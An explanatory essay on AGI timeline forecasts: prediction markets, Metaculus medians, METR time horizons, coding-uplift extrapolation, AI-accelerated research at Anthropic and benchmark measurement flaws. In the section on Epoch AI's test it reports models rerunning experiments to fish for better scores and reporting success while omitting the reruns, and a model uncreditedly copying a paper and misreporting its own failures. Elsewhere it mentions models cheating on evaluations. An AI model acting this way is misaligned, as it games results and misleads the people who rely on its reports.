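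Manifold's headline date for AGI is easy to misread because it is a mean rather than a median. The date comes from *AGI When?*, the market behind the countdown clock on the site's AI page, which asks when an AI will be able to pass a demanding Turing test. A trader noticed that the page showed "2031 expected" although the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which implies a median no later than 2029. Another trader explained that the page showed the mean. The mean weights each year by its probability, so a small chance of a date in the 2040s moves it later by more than a small chance of 2026 moves it earlier. The median doesn't depend on how distant those late years are. Comparing this "2031" with a Metaculus median of 2030 would suggest that Manifold's traders expected AGI later, although their median was earlier.

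*Forecasting AGI* also gives real-money market prices from early 2025. Kalshi's traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 24%, and Polymarket's put it at 27%. Both are well above the 14% that Manifold's traders gave for AGI actually arriving in 2025. The gap makes sense if traders thought OpenAI might announce AGI as marketing, which the post also treats as a serious possibility. OpenAI had a further reason to care about the term because, under their contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies had reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

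### What has happened to the forecasts since

| When people made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| January–March 2025 | October to December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
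| 6 December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Metaculus's median date for general AI moved three and a half years later in 2025 and then moved back. On 6 December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than in the copy from February 2025. The change in the question's wording can't explain the move to a later date, because it made the target easier to reach. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts later and then earlier over much the same period.

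The median Metaculus forecast barely moved from April 2030 between early 2025 and mid-2026, but the range around it narrowed. The middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038 in the earlier forecast and from March 2028 to October 2036 in the later one. Forecasters had given up on the earliest dates, which were about to pass, and put less probability on a very long wait.

The median forecast for weakly general AI, by contrast, moved about 20 months later in the three years after July 2023, even though AI improved rapidly. The question's criteria probably explain much of this. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only one with an opponent. By February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick thought that AI had met three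 of the criteria and that only *Montezuma's Revenge* remained. This is Mollick's count, not a ruling by Metaculus, but it suggests that the date depends heavily on whether someone makes the effort to get a general-purpose model through a 1980s video game and publish the result.

The question was still open in mid-2026, when forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would resolve by 23 September 2026 and a 50% chance that it would resolve by 3 September 2027. By early December 2026, there was no report that it had resolved.

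The mid-2026 forecasts also seem inconsistent with each other. The median answer to a third question, on how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Adding medians like this isn't strictly valid, and only 357 people had answered the third question, compared with 1,900 for general AI. But some forecasters may really expect superintelligence to exist before anyone has shown that a robot can build the Ferrari, as the general AI question requires.

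In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page that displays Kalshi's prices, showed a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, a 26% chance before 2028 and a 44% chance before 2030. These figures could be too high as forecasts of AGI, because a company can announce something it hasn't built. They could also be too low, because a rival such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind might build AGI first, and then the contract wouldn't pay.

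In 2025, Manifold's traders seem to have pushed their forecasts for AGI much further into the future. In the spring, its markets gave a 52% chance of AGI before 2029. Late in the year, The Information reported that traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. It didn't say which of Manifold's many markets it used, so some of the difference may come from how the markets defined AGI.

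### Why a price is not quite a probability

Five-year contracts tie up money. Suppose that a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within five years, and that a savings account pays 4.5% a year. A dollar in five years' time is then worth

1 / 1.045⁵ ≈ $0.80 today.

Suppose also that every trader thinks the chance of AGI is 5%. To them, a "yes" contract is worth 0.05 × 80 = 4 cents and a "no" contract is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 cents. But the two prices on the exchange have to add up to $1, so if "yes" costs 15 cents, "no" costs 85. Every trader thinks "yes" is overpriced, but none can profit by betting against it, because they would pay 85 cents for a contract worth 76. Buying "no" becomes profitable only when "yes" costs more than 24 cents. So the price of "yes" can stay anywhere from 4 to 24 cents, even though every trader thinks the chance is 5%.

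If traders agree on a probability p and a future dollar is worth d today, the price can settle anywhere between dp and 1 − d(1 − p). For p = 50% and d = 0.80, that is 40 to 60 cents. When p is small, nearly all of the range lies above p, so a long-dated market can greatly overstate the probability of an unlikely event but can understate it only slightly. An exchange can shrink the range by paying interest on money in open positions, as Kalshi has done. Manifold's traders don't lose bank interest on mana, but they can't use mana tied up until 2030 for other bets in the meantime.

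Locked-up money can't fully explain the price of Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement in 2025, which traded at 27 cents with less than a year to run. If all traders had put the chance at 5%, the same calculation would allow a price of at most 9 cents. Either many traders thought an announcement was fairly likely, or too few people who knew better were paying attention.

Few people trade these contracts. Polymarket's 2025 contract attracted 1,000 traders and $358,000 in total, according to Struct's trading data page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week in late 2025. Traders who want quick results prefer questions that resolve soon, so those prices get much more scrutiny than prices on AGI. Manifold's markets had even fewer traders, with about 220 in its market on AGI before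 2030 and 23 in its copy of the Metaculus general-AI question.

A further bias comes from what AGI might do to the winners. A trader who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to buy "yes", since nobody will be around to spend the winnings. The same applies if AI makes everyone so rich that an extra dollar is useless. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before the deadline, and that in a fifth of the cases in which it does, the payout is worthless. "Yes" then pays usefully in 40% of all cases and "no" in 50%. Ignoring interest, traders would set the price at about

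40 / (40 + 50) = 44%,

which is 6 points below the true probability. This pushes the price down, while locked-up money tends to push the price of unlikely events up, and nobody knows how far the two cancel out.

Metaculus avoids the problem of locked-up money because forecasting there is free, but its scoring also fails to reward some correct forecasts. One of its questions asks whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, and the forecast in mid-2026 was 1%. Forecasters who give a high probability lose points if humans survive, and can't receive any if humans are extinct. The general-AI question is open until the end of 2199, so people who correctly forecast AGI in the 22nd century will never see their scores.

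### Who decides whether it happened?

Traders also have to predict how the person running the market will interpret the rules. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. Its creator promised to resolve it "yes" if they believed that weak AGI existed and a majority of industry experts agreed. The description linked to the Metaculus question, and some traders bet "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, even though the creator had said they would go by expert opinion and not by Metaculus's strict criteria. The creator, who would decide the outcome, was also betting "no". They expected weak AGI to arrive in time but doubted that the experts would recognise it. The 29% therefore combined forecasts on at least two different questions.

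The tests that would settle these questions may never take place. On *AGI When?*, traders pointed out that nobody seemed to have planned a suitable Turing test, apart from one for a long-running bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Developers also train their models to be honest, so a system with the ability to pass might still be bad at pretending to be human. When researchers reported in 2025 that people in five-minute conversations had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, one trader called it strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or very soon would. Others replied that a high-quality test would need expert judges and hours of conversation. Metaculus's weakly general AI question has a similar problem, because it limits the SAT exams allowed in a system's training data. Developers train on huge amounts of text from the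 internet and have no reason to filter out old exam papers to meet that condition.

In November 2025 a Manifold moderator tried to make the site's AGI markets more consistent by tying the year-by-year markets to another on the specific year AGI will arrive, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*. If that market resolves "no" for a given year and every earlier one, so does the matching year-by-year market. If it resolves "yes", the moderators will look at the details. This makes contradictory results less likely, but people who had bought in the spring now held a bet with different rules.

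Contracts that depend on an announcement can also be disputed, as Brockman's comments at the launch of GPT-6 Astra show. Polymarket's 2025 contract would have paid out if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced that it had created AGI. Brockman was giving his personal view, but as OpenAI's president he is arguably an official representative. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, argues that OpenAI did not officially declare anything, and that Brockman was claiming an era had started, not reporting that a system had passed a test. That seems the better reading, but a trader who had bet on "yes" could make a decent case for the other one. They would be disputing the meaning of a press briefing, even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do.

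### How accurate are long-dated forecasts?

Metaculus has a good record on political and economic questions that resolve soon. Manifold says its forecasts are "on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability". Sites measure this by checking, for example, whether about 30% of the events to which they gave a 30% chance happened. To do the same for five-year forecasts, they need many questions that opened at least five years ago and have since resolved. Manifold launched only at the end of 2021, so its figure mainly reflects questions that resolved quickly. People who are good at predicting next month's election may not be good at predicting the technology of 2031.

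Few of the AGI questions have produced results so far. Polymarket's 2025 contract had traded at 27 cents and ended the year at a tenth of a cent. On Metaculus, the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026 when made in July 2023, and 14 October 2026 when made in early 2025. Both dates passed without a resolution. These results don't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 27% or 50% chance often fail to happen. The two Metaculus medians also belong to the same question, so they are closer to one miss than to two. Even a larger set of AI questions would be less informative than it looked, because unexpectedly fast or slow progress would make all the forecasts err in the same direction.

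The forecasts also depend a lot on who makes them. In 2022, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of general AI, as Metaculus defines it, by 2048. Two years later, Metaculus forecasters gave the same chance by 2027. ChatGPT came out in between, which explains some of the 21-year difference. But Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AGI are probably unusually interested in AI. They also aren't independent of other forecasters. In December 2026, the "key factors" on the general-AI page included the AI Futures Project's November update, which says an intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 after all.

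Surveys, rather than markets, provide the closest thing to a test of these forecasts over several years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' predictions from 2016 with what happened. The median prediction for AI that could sort previously unseen objects into classes was mid-2020, and the article dates the achievement to 2021. The researchers also expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022 and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023, but the article counts neither as achieved when it was written. Its author found it hard to date exactly when AI first managed a task, so an apparent error of a year or so could be due to the grading as easily as to the forecast.

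## How is a dated forecast built from trends?

Forecasters who explain their dates usually start from a trend. They choose something measurable that has grown steadily, estimate its growth rate, decide what level would amount to the AI they have in mind, and calculate when the trend will reach that level.

If a quantity is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

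Solving for the time at which it reaches a target T gives

t = d × log₂(T / H₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, so the wait is that number multiplied by the time each doubling takes. The date moves later by one doubling time if the true starting value is half what the forecaster thought, but the whole wait doubles if each doubling takes twice as long as expected.

### Training compute and its limits

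Training compute is an obvious trend to extend, because the record goes back decades. At 80,000 Hours' rates of fourfold annual growth in compute and threefold in efficiency, developers will have 10,000 times today's effective compute in

log(10,000) / log(12) ≈ 3.7 years.

The figure for algorithms is the less certain of the two. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That range means a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which changes the 3.7 years to between 3.0 and 4.7.

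Growth in training compute will also be hard to sustain past about 2030. Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that by 2030 developers could do a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which is roughly what fourfold annual growth would require. It found that electricity and chips were the tightest limits. AI companies can get more chips quickly while they can still take factory capacity from phones and other products. Once they use most of the world's leading-edge capacity, their supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories, which takes years.

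Money is the other limit. Suppose chips deliver 40% more computation per dollar each year, close to the recent trend. Spending on the largest training run would then have to grow about 2.9-fold a year for training compute to grow fourfold a year. A company that spends $5 billion on a run today would need more than $300 billion for one at the end of 2030.

Investors are more likely to provide such sums if revenue keeps up, and so far it has. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Such rapid growth can't last long. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue that grew tenfold every year would take in $10 trillion after three years, about a third of current US output.

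80,000 Hours' guide concludes that by about 2028–2032, AI will either be good enough to speed up its own development or have begun to improve more slowly. This is one reason forecasters' probability distributions are usually lopsided.

Forecasters can't derive a date for general AI from a date for 10,000 times today's compute alone, because nobody knows how much compute general AI needs. They also need a measure of what the models can do.

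### METR's time horizon

Forecasters most often use a measure from METR, which first times people on tasks that require research or software engineering skills. According to the blog emptysqua.re, these people earn bonuses for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. METR sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. AI models then try the same tasks with no time limit. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

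Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1.

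GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 50 minutes. By the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours and 20 minutes, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), with a confidence interval of under three hours to over 12.

METR measures the trend by how long the best models' horizon takes to double. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

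| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

People usually summarise this as a doubling time of about seven months before 2024 and about four months since. The second and third rows show that changing the tasks alone made recent progress look about 20% faster. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, which is one of several weaknesses in the data.

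METR updated the measure again in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

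### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose that in September 2026 the best model can do three-hour tasks with 80% success, and we want to know when a model will be equally reliable on tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours. Those tasks are about 56 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.8 times (log₂ 56).

| Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 months | February 2028 |
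| 4 months | 23 months | August 2028 |
| 7 months | 41 months | February 2030 |

Using the recent trend instead of the older one moves the date by a year and a half. The recent trend is based on fewer models, and there is a plausible reason to expect it to end. A 2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that progress sped up because developers were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a very low level. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of total spending. Its share is already sizeable, but METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

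The required success rate matters about as much. GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about 40 hours, presumably at the 50% success rate that METR normally reports. Reaching 167 hours would take only about two more doublings, or a little over seven months at 3.6 months each, which gives April 2027. So a forecaster could say that AI will do a month's work by spring 2027 if it has to succeed half the time, or by summer 2028 if it has to succeed four times out of five.

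### Does each doubling take the same time?

The AI Futures Project's first model, which it published alongside *AI 2027*, gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters argued that each doubling requires fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, but going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require new skills.

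If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

This can never exceed 10d, however many doublings are needed. The table applies both kinds of growth to the three-hour horizon, with an initial doubling time of four months.

| Target at 80% success | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 23 months | 18 months |
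| One working year (2,000 hours) | 38 months | 25 months |
| Ten working years | 51 months | 30 months |
| Tasks of any length | Never | 40 months |

A physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized this part of the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Titotal objected that the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of the data. On the assumptions in the table, for example, AI that could manage only three-second tasks today would still handle tasks of any length within 40 months. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that a graph the group had shared to illustrate the curve didn't match the one in the model.

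Eli Lifland replied for the group. He accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea that growth in time horizons should speed up. An AI that matched the best people at everything could do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or justify choosing 10% over 3% or 20%.

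In August 2026, the group's own *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described two "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on time horizons. First, it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people who disagree about how much the trend will speed up can get vastly different dates.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The forecasters' favourite method is now to extrapolate coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at the leading companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The forecasters assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

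uplift(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d).

The method uses today's uplift, the time it takes the part of that uplift above 1 to double, and the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028.

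The choice of target affects this forecast less than it affects one based on time horizons. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The date depends much more on the size of today's uplift, and the evidence on that is poor.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
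| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study of developers | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | September 2027 |

METR's figures are probably too low, because its study missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that 30–50% of the developers were holding back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

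The figure from Anthropic's survey is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey was weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Kokotajlo's 2 is a judgement between these two sources, informed by a researcher's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research as a whole.

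His doubling time is also a compromise. According to Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the models in that period, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Using 3.5 months instead would move the forecast date for the automated coder from May 2028 to November 2027.

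METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem of missing tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so this figure measures only the gain from one model to the other and can't supply the starting value in the formula. But it suggests that uplift is still rising quickly on at least one research task.

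### Later, then earlier

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, mostly because its forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before it could fully automate programming. In 2026, the project began moving the dates earlier.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
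| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the group gave several reasons in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. It had switched to METR's expanded tasks and added newer models. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

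In August the forecasters combined time horizons with two newer methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but the ranges remained very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. Both forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible.

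The group made its largest revision less than three months later, in response to evidence from inside Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

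The main published measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes unreleased models. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were close to 1.3 or 3.

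When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The trend can also depend on whether the analysis includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos Preview came out, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The recent internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

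METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

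The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo had used Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 in August. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report.

### The November forecasts

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has sped it up by a factor of

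1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this figure from METR's report. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

The forecasters responded by moving their dates much earlier. They now focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

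They used several methods to get there.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
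| Tom Davidson's simple model, which assumes a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. If its staff overestimate their uplift, or if METR's 1.7 is too high, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The February 2027 date also depends on what the forecasters assume about the recent past. It moved later when they kept only simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, as well as by 1.7 in November.

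The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. It also hadn't worked out why its previous model had been so far off. A forecaster whose model gave a 4% probability to what happened has good reason to change the forecast and to be less confident in the model's next version.

### How much faster must researchers be working?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

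Effective compute grows partly because companies buy more chips, and AI that helps with research doesn't speed up those purchases, so all the extra growth has to come from better algorithms. On 80,000 Hours' rates, algorithms would have to improve about 3.3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

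Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. If compute stays the same, it would take four to nine times as much labour to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so researchers need even more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that they need a tenfold increase in labour in total. Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models, which is close to her figure.

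The square-root assumption is the weakest step. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds research back more than Cotra assumes, researchers would have to be working more than ten times as fast as before to explain METR's result. At some point it becomes more likely that METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

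### Can AI do the research by itself?

A company can get a large speedup from AI while people still choose what to work on and judge the results. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do both itself, and the evidence suggests that this will take longer.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether models could invent a useful training method from scratch (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent paper that the models had never seen, on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access, and asked them to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one. They then compared the models' improvement with the one humans had achieved in the paper.

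Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye's team compared the methods after similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. The remaining gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A company that used these models for research would have to pay people to check everything, which would reduce the time it saved.

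Newer models did better, but they probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing the paper's method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several experiments went badly. Models that already knew the idea still fell short of the published result, so coming up with it was not the only obstacle.

Epoch AI's test covers one technique, and the paper was chosen because it had succeeded, so human researchers given the same task might also fail to match it. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from two case studies with unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

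These findings are compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR studied people and AI working together on goals that the company could measure, while Epoch AI studied AI working alone. Anthropic's researchers also had access to unreleased models that Epoch AI couldn't test. Both results would make sense if AI now does most of the programming and experiments very quickly, but people still supply most of the ideas worth testing.

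A forecast of 2027 is difficult because the trends it extends mostly measure what AI already does well. METR's November update to its time horizons included a task closer to what AI still lacks, which was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A score of zero provides no growth rate to extrapolate, so forecasters have to guess when models will begin to succeed at such work.

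## Are the measurements good enough to forecast from?

The tests behind these forecasts show fairly reliably that AI is improving quickly, and roughly how quickly. They are much less reliable for measuring how capable the best models are today, and even less reliable for judging whether a model could do somebody's job. A forecaster needs all three to predict a date by extending a trend.

### What goes into a score

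People tend to treat a benchmark score as a fact about the model alone. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes it in effect as

score = h(ability; prompting, computing budget, grader) + error,

where h stands for one version of one test. If any of these changes during the years that a trend covers, the line on the chart can bend even though the models are improving at a steady rate.

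Prompting includes the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from one software platform to another and ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of this could be chance, but METR thinks the old scaffold probably suited GPT-4o slightly better. A switch that lowers older models' scores and raises newer models' scores makes progress look faster.

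GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, but the launch chart compared it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. Some of the jump on the chart may therefore come from the adapter.

The computing budget is how much a model may write, or how many attempts it may make, before it has to answer. Costa cites research showing that scores at a fixed budget can understate models' abilities and even change their ranking. If testers raise the budget every year, the trend reflects both better models and larger budgets. If they keep it fixed, models that benefit from longer reasoning look worse than they are. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind. Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra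 to run a pilot experiment on other models, and Astra set the budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models.

Scores also depend on the grader. Costa cites a study in which the same answers got different scores when researchers replaced the language model that judged them. METR mostly uses programs to check results, and its staff then look for runs in which the model cheated. If newer models cheat more often and the reviewers miss some of it, the measured trend will be too steep.

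### When the test changes

For version 1.1 of its time horizon estimates, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally removed or revised tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

Costa took the seven models that METR had measured on both versions and fitted a line relating the logarithms of their new horizons to those of their old ones. The slope would have been 1 if the new version had made every horizon 20% longer, but it was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Each doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, which is consistent with the shorter doubling times that METR found.

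Seven models are too few to measure the change in slope precisely. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect a change only if it is at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 31 models measured on both versions of the test. Test designers could plan for this by rerunning a wide range of old models whenever they revise a test. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

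The problem is worse when one benchmark replaces another. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, the exam-style test that Metaculus uses in its general-AI question. Costa compared six models' scores on both and found that the slope depended on how the scores were represented.

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit, which stretches differences near 0% and 100% | 0.98 |
| Probit, a similar scale | 1.04 |
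| Plain percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

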